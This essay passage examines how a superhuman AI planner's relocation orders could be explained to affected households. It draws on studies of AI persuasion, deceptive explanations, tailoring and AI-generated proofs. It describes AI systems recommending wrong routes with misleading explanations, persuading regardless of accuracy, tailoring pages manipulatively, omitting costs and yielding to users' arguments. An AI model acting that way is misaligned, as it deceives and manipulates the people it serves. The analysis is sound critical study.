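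A text that people misread can still reassure them. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), Chen, Gao and Liang asked 752 people to play hiring managers. Each participant judged a candidate without help, saw an AI system's recommendation, and then made a final decision. In the second half, participants also saw a rating of the candidate's personality, which mattered more than anything else to the correct answer, and they knew the system did not have it. In this half, they agreed with the system 77.3 per cent of the time when it showed no reasoning, 81.3 per cent when it showed a short piece of reasoning, and 81.7 per cent when it showed a long one.

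Having the personality rating improved people's accuracy by 18.2 percentage points if they saw no reasoning, but by only 15 to 16 points if they did. Part of that difference may have arisen because people who saw the reasoning did slightly better in the first half. The researchers used a model to condense the reasoning before showing it to people, much as commercial chatbots do for their users. This makes the result more relevant to the valley, where the household will also read a condensed version and may also know something the planner doesn't.

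Explanations can reassure people who don't understand them. *Explainability pitfalls* (Ehsan and Riedl, 2024) describes an experiment in which people watched videos of three robots crossing a field of boulders and lava. All three took the same route, but one explained itself only by displaying unlabelled numbers. People with a background in AI found this robot the hardest to understand but still rated it more intelligent. People without that background took its "cryptic incomprehensibility" as a sign of intelligence. The researchers had included the numbers in good faith, as a baseline. If this effect is general, a superhuman planner might gain authority from the parts of its reasoning that nobody can assess.

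*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) argues that displayed reasoning encourages people to treat a system as a thinker who knows better than they do. Users often see only a summary by a smaller model, or a label such as "analysing". Lack and colleagues report no experiment, but they would actively discourage people from asking models for reasons. That seems an overreaction in the valley, where the household would then have an order but no reasons to challenge.

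Reasons also affect whether people think the state has treated someone fairly. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, showed 4,250 people in Germany letters in which an authority decided on a refugee's request to move, a place in a daycare centre, or a university application. Some letters carried an official's signature, and others described the decision as fully automated. The letters also gave different kinds of reasons. Participants rated the decisions' fairness on a seven-point scale.

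| Reason in the letter | Daycare example | Rise in rating for automated decisions, compared with no reason |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | The decision follows "the applicable regulations" | 0.30 |
| General rule | Places depend on capacity near the family's home | 0.48 |
| What would have changed the result | Applying to centres further away could have led to an offer | 1.10 |
| Cause in this case | The centres the mother chose have no places | 1.22 |

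When decisions came with no reason, an empty reason or a general rule, people rated human decisions about half a point fairer than automated ones. When decisions came with either kind of individual reason, the gap shrank to about 0.2 points and was no longer statistically significant for decisions about refugees and university places.

Participants rated specific reasons much higher than empty ones. An authority that gives specific reasons arguably does treat people more fairly, but participants could not check whether any of the reasons were true. A daycare letter that falsely said centres were full would have contained the same words and received the same rating. The study shows how a government could make automated orders more acceptable, whether or not its explanations are faithful.

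### Persuasion and the value of acceptance

The planner would also be a better persuader than any official. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments in which AI systems and people tried to persuade 6,923 participants in written conversations. In the main experiment, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The AI systems moved them 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, even though the debaters included four world champions, had chosen the topics, had prepared for weeks and could win cash prizes. Of the participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a person, depending on the group that person came from. In another experiment, participants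 could give some of a £1 bonus to a children's charity. AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence.

The advantage seems to have come from volume. The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited an AI system to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of checkable claims in a conversation strongly predicted how persuasive it was. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) likewise reports that earlier research points to factual richness as a main source of AI persuasion, with mixed results on tailoring messages to individuals.

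Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, which suggests that making more claims did not persuade people simply by giving them more good reasons. Participants' sense that a speaker had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the speaker's claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). They could hardly tell that some of the AI systems were more accurate than the human speakers and others far less accurate.

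A single page gives much less room than a ten-turn conversation, so the planner might persuade no better on paper than a good debater. Having the government let households question the planner would otherwise be an obvious improvement, but it would restore the planner's advantage. The effects also faded, from 12.9 points immediately afterwards to 1.9 points at a follow-up five to ten months later, but a household has only a few weeks to appeal.

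What, then, could the government conclude if most households accepted their pages? As with the convincing riverbed pages, that depends on how often readers would also accept a page for a wrong order:

odds that the order is right, given acceptance = odds beforehand × P(accept | right) / P(accept | wrong)

On the earlier figure, 92 per cent of the planner's orders are right. If households accept 90 per cent of the pages for right orders and 88 per cent of those for wrong ones, an acceptance raises the probability that the order is right only to 92.2 per cent. If they still accept 90 per cent of the pages for right orders but only 30 per cent of those for wrong ones, it rises to 97.2 per cent. A government in the first case would report a higher overall acceptance rate, about 90 per cent compared with 85 per cent, even though its evidence is less useful.

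Training the writer on acceptance raises both rates, and the findings about inaccurate claims suggest that readers do little to maintain a gap between them. An acceptance rate alone is therefore almost no evidence that the orders are justified. It would still matter to someone who thinks that actual consent gives an order its authority, provided that the consent was informed.

### When explanations help people catch mistakes

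Explanations do sometimes make people more accurate. In the first half of the hiring experiment, when participants had no more information than the AI system, Chen and colleagues found that displaying its reasoning slightly improved their decisions. The system was better at the task than the participants were, so they improved by deferring to it more, not by catching its errors.

A study of deceptive explanations offers better evidence about catching errors. *Rethinking Explainable AI* (Masters, Gallagher and colleagues, 2025) asked 50 people to choose between routes on maps that showed each route's journey time. An AI system then recommended a route that was typically slower, such as one a shopkeeper might pay it to recommend to bring traffic past the shop, and people could change their minds. One version of the system gave a long, entirely true lecture about irrelevant topics such as traffic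 signals and topography. Another compared the recommended route only with worse ones. Each of these changed people's minds more than 43 per cent of the time. Versions that relied on formulas or flattery did so 15 and 18 per cent of the time, respectively. Overall, 88 per cent of participants changed their minds at least once. When asked which version they would install in their own car, 40 per cent chose the lecturing one.

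The researchers then replaced the explanations with a table that ranked the routes by speed. The system still recommended the wrong route, but it changed people's minds only 10.7 per cent of the time. Part of the improvement may have come from removing the misleading text rather than adding the table. Either way, people resisted bad advice much better when they could compare the relevant facts for themselves. The study was small, the stakes were low, and the right answer was easy to see once the times were side by side.

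AI models show some of the same mixture of judgement and gullibility. In *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025), a user disputed a model's answer and proposed another. Models switched to the user's answer more often when the user gave fuller reasoning, whether or not that reasoning was correct. But they switched less often when their original answer was right, and fuller reasoning also helped them correct more of their mistakes. These results offer some hope for using models to check pages, but they don't justify trusting whichever argument a model is most likely to accept.

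Ehsan and Riedl recommend designing explanations to make people reflect before accepting them, for example by asking what would have happened if some fact had been different. They don't report a test of this strategy. A page could invite the household to work out whether it would have to move if its home were more expensive, but the question would help only if the household had some way to find out the answer.

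The government could also borrow the plain table, listing every home on the street with its height above the river, flood-risk grade, compensation cost and the planner's decision. A household could then see whether a neighbour in the same position had been allowed to stay. The household could check the heights and costs, but it would still have to take the planner's flood-risk grades on trust.

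## Different explanations for different audiences

A tailored explanation is one whose writer chooses the content or form for a particular audience. A table of heights and flood-risk grades would suit a retired engineer, but a couple next door who have never used a contour map might learn more from two plain sentences. Governments have usually had to write one text for everybody because writing hundreds cost too much, whereas the planner could write a different page for each household at almost no cost.

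Suppose the engineer and the couple are among the 50 households at moderate risk that have to move because their homes are cheap to compensate. They live next door to each other on Mill Lane, and each home has a 2 per cent chance each year of flooding to a depth of about a metre. Compensation would cost £140,000 for each home, and either household could have stayed if its compensation had cost more than £190,000. A more expensive house across the lane has the same flood risk, and its owners are staying.

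### Wording, reasons and values

The planner could fit its wording to the reader. The engineer's page might give "a 2 per cent annual probability of flooding to one metre", and the couple's might read "about once in fifty years, up to an adult's waist". Both describe the same risk, but the wording can steer people. A 2 per cent annual risk is also a 98 per cent chance of staying dry this year, and a 45 per cent chance of at least one flood in thirty years (1 − 0.98³⁰). All these figures are correct, but a writer who wanted the couple to leave quietly would choose the 45 per cent figure.

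The planner could also vary which true reasons it mentions. The couple have small children, so they would want to know how fast the water could rise at night. The engineer might care more that the river bank upstream is wearing away. If both are part of the planner's reasoning, it seems helpful to give each household the one that matters most to it. But the planner could also mention compensation costs to the engineer, who likes the state to save money, and omit them from the couple's page because the couple would be furious.

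Pages can also appeal to different values. If the couple are devout Christians, their page could argue that people who love their neighbours should not make rescuers risk their lives for them. The engineer's page could argue that repeated flood repairs waste other people's taxes. The two households might then accept the same order for different reasons, each thinking the other's reason should not matter, and the government might not believe in either reason.

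### One explanation for the whole community

Lazar rejects a duty to tailor explanations to individuals because rulers owe explanations mainly to the political community. Suppose a household needs to move, and officials relocate it without the authority to do so. The household may have little to complain about, but everyone else does, because citizens together have a right to decide who exercises power over them and how. An explanation therefore has to let citizens in general judge how the government is using its power. Being a citizen requires some understanding, and Lazar thinks it would be neither plausible nor fair to adjust that requirement to each person regardless of their competence or effort.

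On this view, the person affected sometimes need not receive an explanation. Lazar's example is a military that uses AI against an enemy. The military owes the enemy no explanation, but it must explain its decisions, in a secure setting, to representatives of the civilians it protects.

This argument shows that the government has no duty to write 200 different pages, though writing them could still be a good idea. It also shows that the pages could not replace an explanation to the public. Even if each of the 50 households received a fully accurate page about its own home, the public would not learn that the government was moving people out of cheap homes and leaving their neighbours in expensive ones.

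A single standard also fails people who do not meet it. If the standard assumes that a reasonably competent citizen can read a contour map, the couple get an explanation they cannot use. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, suggests a middle course between one explanation for everyone and a separate one for each person. Regulators should follow what Abiri calls the principle of familiarity and present rules and reasons in forms that a particular community already finds credible. If people in the valley have always marked past floods on the church wall, the government could explain its risk grades by those marks. This is sensible advice about form, but Abiri uses "legitimacy" to mean people's belief that power is rightful, and a misleading page could also produce that belief.

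### What a particular patient would want to know

Someone who favours individual tailoring can also appeal to equality. An engineer gets far more from the same text than the couple next door does, so people with unequal knowledge may need different texts to have equal access to the same reasons. British medical law already works partly on this basis.

*Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015) concerned a woman with diabetes whose baby was injured at birth. Her diabetes gave her a 9 to 10 per cent risk of shoulder dystocia, an emergency in which the baby's shoulders get stuck during delivery. Her doctor did not tell her. The doctor's policy was not to mention this risk because women who knew of it would ask for a caesarean section, which she thought was usually against their interests.

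The UK Supreme Court held that the doctor should have told her. Doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of the material risks of a treatment and of reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider it significant, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would. Whether a risk is material therefore depends on its size, but also on what the harm would do to the patient's life, how much she wants the benefits of the treatment, and what alternatives she has.

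The first half of this test resembles Lazar's standard of the reasonably competent citizen. The second half adds whatever the particular patient cares about. Tailoring under this rule mostly means telling patients more than the standard reader would need. There are narrow exceptions: a patient can ask not to hear about the risks, and a doctor can withhold information that would seriously damage the patient's health. But the court said that doctors must not use the health exception to stop a patient from making a choice the doctor disagrees with.

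The judges also said that working out the risks of an operation takes medical skill, but whether to tell the patient about them is not a purely medical question, because she may accept or refuse the operation for non-medical reasons. Similarly, the planner's skill with rivers gives it no special claim to decide what the couple should know.

The court wanted doctors to have a dialogue with their patients. A doctor cannot meet the duty by "bombarding the patient with technical information", or by routinely asking for a signature on a consent form. The court accepted that consultations are short, but said the law has to make hurried doctors stop and talk. The planner would not have the excuse of too little time, since it could talk to every household at once.

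The comparison is imperfect because Mrs Montgomery could have refused the treatment, whereas the couple can only decide whether to challenge the order. For them, the natural equivalent of a material risk is any fact that a reasonable household would consider significant when deciding whether to appeal, which plainly includes the effect of the home's price.

### Why a formula is not enough

In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union considered an automated decision in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment found her uncreditworthy. The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, entitles people in her position to "meaningful information about the logic involved". An Austrian court asked the Court of Justice what that phrase requires.

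The judges held that it gives people a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet that standard. The main purpose of the right is to let people express their view of a decision and contest it, which they cannot properly do without understanding the reasons for it. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell the woman how far different data about her would have changed the result. For the couple on Mill Lane, the sentence about £190,000 would be this kind of explanation.

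Under this ruling, the government could not satisfy the couple's right by publishing reasoning that takes a lifetime to read. The judges held that complexity does not remove the duty to explain. They seem to have assumed that a concise account of the principles actually applied is always possible. With a superhuman planner it may not be, and the government would then have to break the rule or stop using the planner for such decisions.

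In the same case, the information that Dun & Bradstreet gave the woman suggested that her credit was very good, although she had been refused the contract because an assessment found the opposite. The Court of Justice held that the company would have to explain the discrepancy if the Austrian court confirmed it.

### Accepting one order for different reasons

Neither court had to decide whether an authority may appeal to values it does not share. Philosophers of public reason disagree about the related question of whether people must share the reasons that justify a law.

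The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three positions. Under strong consensus, the same reasons must justify a law to everyone, and the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas may hold this view. Under weak consensus, which seems to be Rawls's position, people can rely on different reasons as long as everyone could accept all of them as valid considerations. The engineer might accept the order mainly because it saves public money and the couple mainly because it protects children, but each can see that the other's reason counts for something. Convergence, which Gerald Gaus and Kevin Vallier defend, drops this condition. If the couple's faith gives them sufficient reason to go, and the engineer's views on tax give him sufficient reason, the order is justified to all of them even if they share no reason.

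The case for convergence is that a law has to be justified to each person it binds. If people can be justified in accepting it for different reasons, they don't seem to need to share those reasons. On this view, pages that appealed to each household's own values could be ideal public justifications.

Jonathan Quong objects that convergence depends on a disputed philosophical claim. The engineer would have to believe that a religious argument he considers worthless can justify the order to the couple. Baldwin Wong defends convergence on this point in *Accessibility, Pluralism, and Honesty*, arguing that philosophers can treat people's different standards of reasoning as a social fact without requiring every citizen to accept a theory about them.

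Other critics argue that a law is hard to apply when people accept it for unrelated reasons. Within a year, the valley's planner might consider moving another street, where repairs would be cheap but rescues would be dangerous. The couple's reason would support the move and the engineer's would not, so their earlier agreement would not help the government decide. Critics also worry that citizens who see only private reasons lose the assurance that others are committed to reasoning with them in public.

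Gaus replies to the charge of manipulation with a story about himself. He thinks virtue theory, which bases morality on good character, is mistaken, but a colleague of his believes it. He points out to her that her theory favours one property rule over another. He has not deceived her, and he has treated her as someone entitled to reason from her own beliefs.

Wong thinks colleagues may openly offer each other reasons they do not accept, but officials may not offer such reasons to citizens. Wong argues that citizens own political power collectively, so an official who uses it is a trustee and must decide on grounds that the other owners can assess. Being honest about the practice would not make it respectful, because "honest disrespect and manipulation are still forms of disrespect and manipulation". This seems right about the grounds of the order itself, since the couple will lose their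 house whatever they think of the argument, whereas Gaus's colleague can disagree with him and keep her property.

Convergence also requires more than a persuasive argument. Each person must have a sufficient reason, one that their other commitments do not defeat. The couple's page might quote the Bible on loving one's neighbour. But the Bible also tells of Naboth, who refused to give up his family's vineyard to a king and is clearly the wronged party in the story. A planner that could find the first passage could also find the second. If it quoted only the first, it would give the couple a reason to go without showing that the reason is sufficient.

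### Arguing from values one does not hold

Rawls himself allows a limited form of such argument, which he calls conjecture in *Public Reason Revisited*. The speaker starts from what he believes are someone else's basic religious or philosophical beliefs and tries to show that they support a reasonable political position. For example, a secular liberal might argue to a believer that God sets limits on what people may do to one another, so the believer has religious grounds for tolerance. Rawls requires conjecture to be "sincere and not manipulative". The speaker must say openly that he does not assert the premises and explain why he is arguing from them.

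Rawls did not count conjecture as public reasoning. He held that citizens may bring religious doctrines into political debate only if, in due course, they or others also give political reasons strong enough to support the same conclusion. A religious argument on the couple's page could therefore accompany the public case for the order but not replace it.

The legal scholar Micah Schwartzman developed conjecture more fully in 2012 and defended it against the objections that it is insincere, that it is a kind of cultural imperialism, and that outsiders lack the authority to interpret other people's doctrines. The British philosophers Matthew Clayton and David Stevens still think politicians should not use conjecture. They argue that a politician who searches scripture for support for a liberal conclusion will find it, and that believers will notice the hidden agenda. They would leave religious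 arguments to citizens who share the faith.

In *Conjecture and the Division of Justificatory Labour*, Wong replies that having a view in advance is disingenuous only if the speaker hides it. His example is US senator Bernie Sanders, who spoke in 2015 at Liberty University, an evangelical Christian college. Sanders, a secular Jew, quoted Matthew and Amos to argue that Christians should find extreme inequality intolerable. He openly acknowledged that he and the students disagreed about abortion, and told them he was no theologian. Some were persuaded, and others at least appreciated his frankness.

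The planner could follow Sanders and begin, "The government does not base this order on any religion, but you may want to consider it in the light of your own." This is easy to disclose, but Wong also requires speakers to remain open to changing their minds, which is harder because the government has already issued the order. The requirement would be meaningful only if a good religious or moral reply from the couple could lead the government to reconsider.

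The worry about authority also changes. Sanders plainly knew less about the Bible than much of his audience, so they could judge his reading of it. The planner might know it better than the couple's own minister, and the couple might be unable to tell a sound interpretation from a merely ingenious one. This makes Clayton and Stevens's division of labour look more attractive. The government could give only the public reasons for the order, and the couple could discuss the rest with people from their church.

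### Whether tailored messages persuade more

If a tailored page persuaded people much more effectively than a general one, a government that wanted acceptance would have a strong motive to misuse tailoring. The evidence is mixed. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4 online. Some opponents received basic facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these facts, participants had 81 per cent higher odds of ending up closer to their opponent's position than when they debated a person. Without the facts, GPT-4 did not clearly do better than people. This suggests that tailoring helped, but a large difference between GPT-4 with the facts and GPT-4 without them would be stronger evidence.

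*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), a much larger study also led by Kobi Hackenburg, found that personalising messages increased persuasion by less than one percentage point on average. It tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain, across 707 political issues. Training the models to persuade, or instructing them to use more facts, made considerably more difference. This fits the later finding that AI's advantage over human debaters came largely from volume.

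The larger study deserves more weight, at least for messages based on a few facts about a person. It doesn't show what a planner could do with a household's medical records and years of its correspondence. Neither experiment tested whether tailoring helps people understand an argument, which is the main reason to tailor. But if the small effect holds for the valley's pages, the government would lose little public acceptance by agreeing to strict limits on how they may differ.

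### When neighbours cannot compare

In *Decision Rules and Conduct Rules* (1984), the legal philosopher Meir Dan-Cohen imagined a society in which the public and its officials live in separate soundproof chambers, a condition he called acoustic separation. Lawmakers could then, for example, tell the public that threats never excuse a crime, so that people resist them as firmly as possible, while telling judges to excuse those who gave in to a terrible threat. Dan-Cohen argued that criminal law sometimes achieves a partial separation, though he did not think it was complete in any real society.

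Giving each household in the valley a different page might, like his example, have a humane purpose. The planner could give anxious households a gentler account and stubborn ones a more alarming one, and perhaps everyone would leave safely with less distress. But each household would see only its own page. The couple could not find out whether the government had applied the same rule to the engineer, and they could not join him in an appeal, because none of them would know they had the same grievance. The planner could also give each household whatever reason worked best, since nobody could compare the pages.

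This suggests a consistency condition: every version must be a simplification of one record, so that recipients who compare notes find differences of detail and no contradictions. The record is a fixed account of how the planner reached its orders. Let R(q) be the answer that follows from the record to a what-if question *q*, and let A(q) and B(q) be the answers that readers would draw from pages A and B. Then:

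A(q) ≈ R(q) for every question page A covers

B(q) ≈ R(q) for every question page B covers

The sign ≈ means that the answers differ at most in detail, as "2 per cent a year" differs from "about once in fifty years". If both pages meet the condition, they cannot contradict each other on any question they both cover. The table applies the condition to the engineer's page and two possible pages for the couple.

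| Page | Reason for the order | Could the household have stayed if its home had cost much more to compensate? |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer's page | The home is at moderate risk, and compensating it would cost £140,000, below the limit of £190,000 | Yes, above £190,000 |
| Couple's page, plain version | The home floods about once in fifty years, and it costs less to compensate than others at the same risk | Yes |
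| Couple's page, alarming version | The lane is too dangerous for anyone to live on | No |

The engineer's page and the plain version pass the test as a pair because, although the couple learn less than the engineer does, nothing on his page would surprise them. The engineer's page fails when paired with the alarming version, and the neighbours would discover this as soon as they talked to each other.

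A page can also fail by omission. If the couple's page read only, "A flood could reach an adult's waist, and your children sleep downstairs," most readers would conclude that the order had nothing to do with money. The condition therefore has to cover the conclusions readers would draw from a page as well as its sentences.

The condition also limits appeals to different values. If the government told the couple that it was moving them because of Christian charity and told the engineer that it was doing so to save taxes, at least one account of its motives would be incomplete and probably false. The two pages would not contradict each other if both gave the same grounds for the order and each then added an openly labelled argument from that household's beliefs.

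Comparing pages would catch isolated deception well. If 10 of the 200 pages contradicted the rest and each household compared its page with three others at random, each of the ten misled households would almost certainly see at least one honest page, though a household with an honest page would have only about a 14 per cent chance of seeing a deceptive one.

Neighbours comparing their pages would not catch a deception that all 200 shared, such as leaving out compensation costs. Somebody therefore has to check the pages against the record, and every page needs a common minimum. The *Montgomery* test supplies a plausible one. Each page would have to include whatever a reasonable household would consider significant in deciding whether to appeal. The planner could tailor only the wording of that information and what it added.

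Some households would have good reasons to keep their pages private, for instance if a page mentioned an illness. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court of Justice of the European Union dealt with a similar conflict between giving one person an explanation and protecting other people's private data. It required the company to give the disputed material to a court or supervisory authority, which would decide how much the woman could see. A court in the valley could compare private pages in the same way. The government could publish the other pages, including the most detailed versions, and the couple could then ask the engineer to go through his page with them.

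## Teaching people to follow the reasoning

If the engineer goes through his page with the couple on Mill Lane, he will have to teach them a little about rivers and probability. The planner could do the same for every household at once. It could try to help people follow more of its reasoning, instead of cutting that reasoning down to what they can already follow.

### Understanding and assent

People assent to an order when they accept that it is right, but to understand it they must be able to use the reasons for it. Alison Hills, in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), treats understanding why something is true as a set of abilities, such as explaining why in one's own words and drawing the right conclusion in a similar case where the reasons differ slightly. Someone who learns a truth from a reliable authority may know it and still have none of these abilities.

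A household deciding whether to appeal mainly needs to be able to apply the reasons to a house it hasn't been told about, notice a wrong step, and say what would have changed the conclusion. Suppose the planner teaches the couple that a river wears away the outside of a bend. An examiner could show them a map of another street and ask which houses are at risk for the same reason. The examiner could also give them an argument in which the inside and outside of the bend are swapped and see whether they notice the mistake, or ask what would happen if the council reinforced the bank.

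The couple might pass this exam and still reject the order, because they think a 2 per cent risk is theirs to take. Another household might fail it and be content with the order. The share of people who agree with an order after a course is therefore a poor measure of how well the course taught them. Simulatability tests, which check whether people can predict a system's decisions, are better, but someone can predict every decision without noticing that some are mistaken.

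### What four grandmasters learned

Teaching is harder when the learner lacks concepts as well as facts. If M is the set of concepts a reasoner uses and H is the set of concepts its audience has, the concept gap is the part of M with no counterpart in H:

concept gap = M \ H

The best evidence that people can close some of this gap comes from chess. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and plays far better than any person. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked inside the program for ideas that human players do not use and tried to teach them to grandmasters (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*).

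AlphaZero represents each position internally as a long list of numbers, *z*, and compares many possible continuations before it moves. The researchers took pairs of continuations, one that AlphaZero preferred and one that it rejected. They then searched for a direction *v* that separated the two:

minimize ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ for every pair

Here z⁺ comes from the preferred continuation and z⁻ from the rejected one. Keeping ‖v‖₁ (the sum of the absolute values of the entries in *v*) small makes the direction depend on only a few of AlphaZero's numbers. Each direction found this way was a candidate concept.

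To count as new, a concept had to be easier to describe in terms of AlphaZero's own games than in terms of human games. It also had to be teachable. To test this, the researchers took an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that did not yet play according to the concept, trained it on some positions that illustrated the concept, and tested it on others. They kept the concept only if this training helped more than training on random positions did.

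Four of the world's leading grandmasters then solved puzzles based on the surviving concepts. Next, they saw AlphaZero's moves for those puzzles and the continuations it predicted. Finally, they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. They had only these examples to learn from, since the concepts came without names or verbal explanations. All four chose AlphaZero's move more often in the last stage than in the first, with gains of 6 to 42 percentage points.

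These players learned something from a machine that no human teacher could have taught them. But each stage had only 12 or 16 puzzles per player, so the smallest gain amounts to one more correct answer. The study also had no comparison group, and the players may partly have learned to expect a strange-looking move. The score measured whether they could apply a concept to new positions, not whether they could tell when AlphaZero was wrong.

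The grandmasters saw only concepts that a weaker machine could learn, so their success is little evidence of whether people could learn the stronger machine's other concepts. The grandmasters had also spent their lives studying chess, whereas most people in the valley have never studied rivers.

### Words for concepts people do not have

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people and machines need new words to communicate, because human words rarely match a machine's concepts exactly. They add a made-up word to a language model's vocabulary and adjust only the numbers that represent that word until it produces the behaviour they want. One such word controls the length of the model's answers, and another makes the answers more varied.

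People already have the concepts of length and variety, so these experiments mainly show that a person can teach a word to a machine. The household needs the machine to teach people. A follow-up by Hewitt and others, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), partly does this by asking the model to describe in ordinary language what a new word means to it. The researchers then put the description in a prompt to see whether it had the same effect as the word. Some descriptions contained "machine-only synonyms", words that people see as unrelated but that affect the model in much the same way, so a description can work on a machine without teaching a person anything.

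The planner might coin the word "undercut" for homes above a bank that the river is hollowing out below the waterline. It could show residents twenty homes, label the undercut ones, and ask them to sort twenty more. If they sorted the new ones correctly and could say what they had looked for, they would have learned the concept and could apply it without the planner's help, which they cannot do with its risk grades.

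### Tutors and answer machines

Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose that models should actively teach people how they reason. Over a long conversation, the model would estimate what the user already knows and tailor its explanations to that, and its success would depend on how well the user understands them. They hope that people could learn superhuman concepts this way instead of falling further behind. They also warn that the approach works better with cooperative models than in high-stakes cases where a model might be deceptive, and that it is hard to evaluate because the user's replies change what the model explains.

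Trials of AI tutors give some idea of what such conversations could achieve with ordinary material. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2025) studied 194 students on a Harvard physics course. In one week, half of them learned about surface tension from an AI tutor at home, while the others had a class built around solving problems together. The groups swapped the following week for a lesson on fluid flow. The median score rose from 2.75 before the lessons to 3.5 after a class and 4.5 after a session with the tutor. Students typically spent 49 minutes with the tutor, compared with an hour in class.

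This is a large gain over a good form of teaching, but the students took the tests straight after the lessons, so the trial does not show how much they remembered later. The course staff had also written out the solutions for the tutor. Its designers thoroughly understood the physics it taught and could have corrected its mistakes. Nobody could write such solutions for the part of the planner's reasoning that exceeds human understanding.

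A tutor can also make people perform better while they learn less. Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, gave nearly a thousand Turkish high school students different kinds of help with mathematics. Those with an ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better on practice problems than students without AI, but 17 per cent worse on a later exam that they took without the chatbot. A version that gave teacher-designed hints raised practice scores by 127 per cent, and students who used it did about as well on the exam as those without AI.

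*Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?*, an Education Week article from November 2026, describes a Stanford review of 1,686 papers, only 52 of which could test cause and effect. Students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently. The couple on Mill Lane could easily end up with the less useful kind of help, because getting a fluent answer from the planner about whether their appeal has any merit is much quicker than learning to judge for themselves.

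### Proofs that experts accept before they understand them

Mathematics is currently the best place to watch experts learn from AI reasoning. Mathematicians are highly trained and motivated, and they can often verify that an AI proof is correct before they understand it.

Experts sometimes catch up with a machine's reasoning quickly. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made in 1946 about how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Park (2026) recounts in *Automation Without Understanding* that nine mathematicians published a companion paper the same day, verifying the argument and translating it into human mathematical language. They had to discuss, simplify and improve it before the field could absorb it. Park concludes that "A proof is a product. Understanding is a capacity", and that only a trained community could turn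 this proof into knowledge others can build on.

Some physicists similarly had the concepts to understand their own mistakes and just needed someone to point to the relevant line. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) describes a set of 50 unpublished research problems that physicists had already solved. When the organisers showed the model GPT-6 Astra the human solutions to the problems it seemed to have got wrong, it responded with arguments that those solutions were mistaken. Its answers to 49 of the 50 problems turned out to be correct. One physicist who had submitted a subtly wrong answer now runs one of his old papers through the model each day.

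The proof about quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, was harder to understand. In autumn 2026, OpenAI gave a committee of five experts a proof that a basic version of the theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The written version is 1,147 pages long, according to Lausson (2026), in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète*.

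The committee withheld the proof while checking it and released the Lean version in November. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), the committee's statement of 25 November, describes the review. The computer settled whether the formal proof was valid. The hard question for the committee was "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". The theorem OpenAI first offered was slightly too weak to show that the theory it constructed was Yang–Mills theory, so the committee wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed. The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work that the construction rests on.

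So they understood the claim well enough to notice a flaw in it and say what would repair it, and they knew enough about the construction to see where it came from. That check took weeks. Douglas and colleagues plan meetings of their group, and later of the wider community, to help people understand why the construction works, but they set no date for reaching that understanding.

### Digesting the Riemann proof

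The gap is wider for the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. It was 17 million lines of Lean, with no accompanying paper. The organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified it within a day. But the mathematician Kevin Buzzard said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett 2026, *After the heroes*).

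*Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the length of a written version of the proof as 60,000 pages. Alpöge had first said more than 250,000, then admitted that this was a joke. Reading 60,000 pages at ten a day, which is fast for research mathematics, would take more than sixteen years.

Other people immediately began shortening and explaining the proof. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online guide, divides it into fourteen components and summarises it in three sentences. The hypothesis is that certain zeros of a function connected with the primes all lie on one line. Roughly, the proof first shows that a particular sum over the primes stays below a bound across long stretches of numbers. A zero to the right of the line would push the sum above that bound, so no such zero exists.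 Because the zeros come in mirror-image pairs on either side of the line, there are none to the left either.

Anyone can check the last step, and specialists know the second one well. Almost all the difficulty is in the first step, which uses most of the hardest techniques in modern number theory. The summary appears to be faithful, and a reader can learn from it that the proof fails if the bound is wrong. But the reader cannot find an error in the argument for the bound. The cost page has the same limitation, because households cannot check its flood-risk grades.

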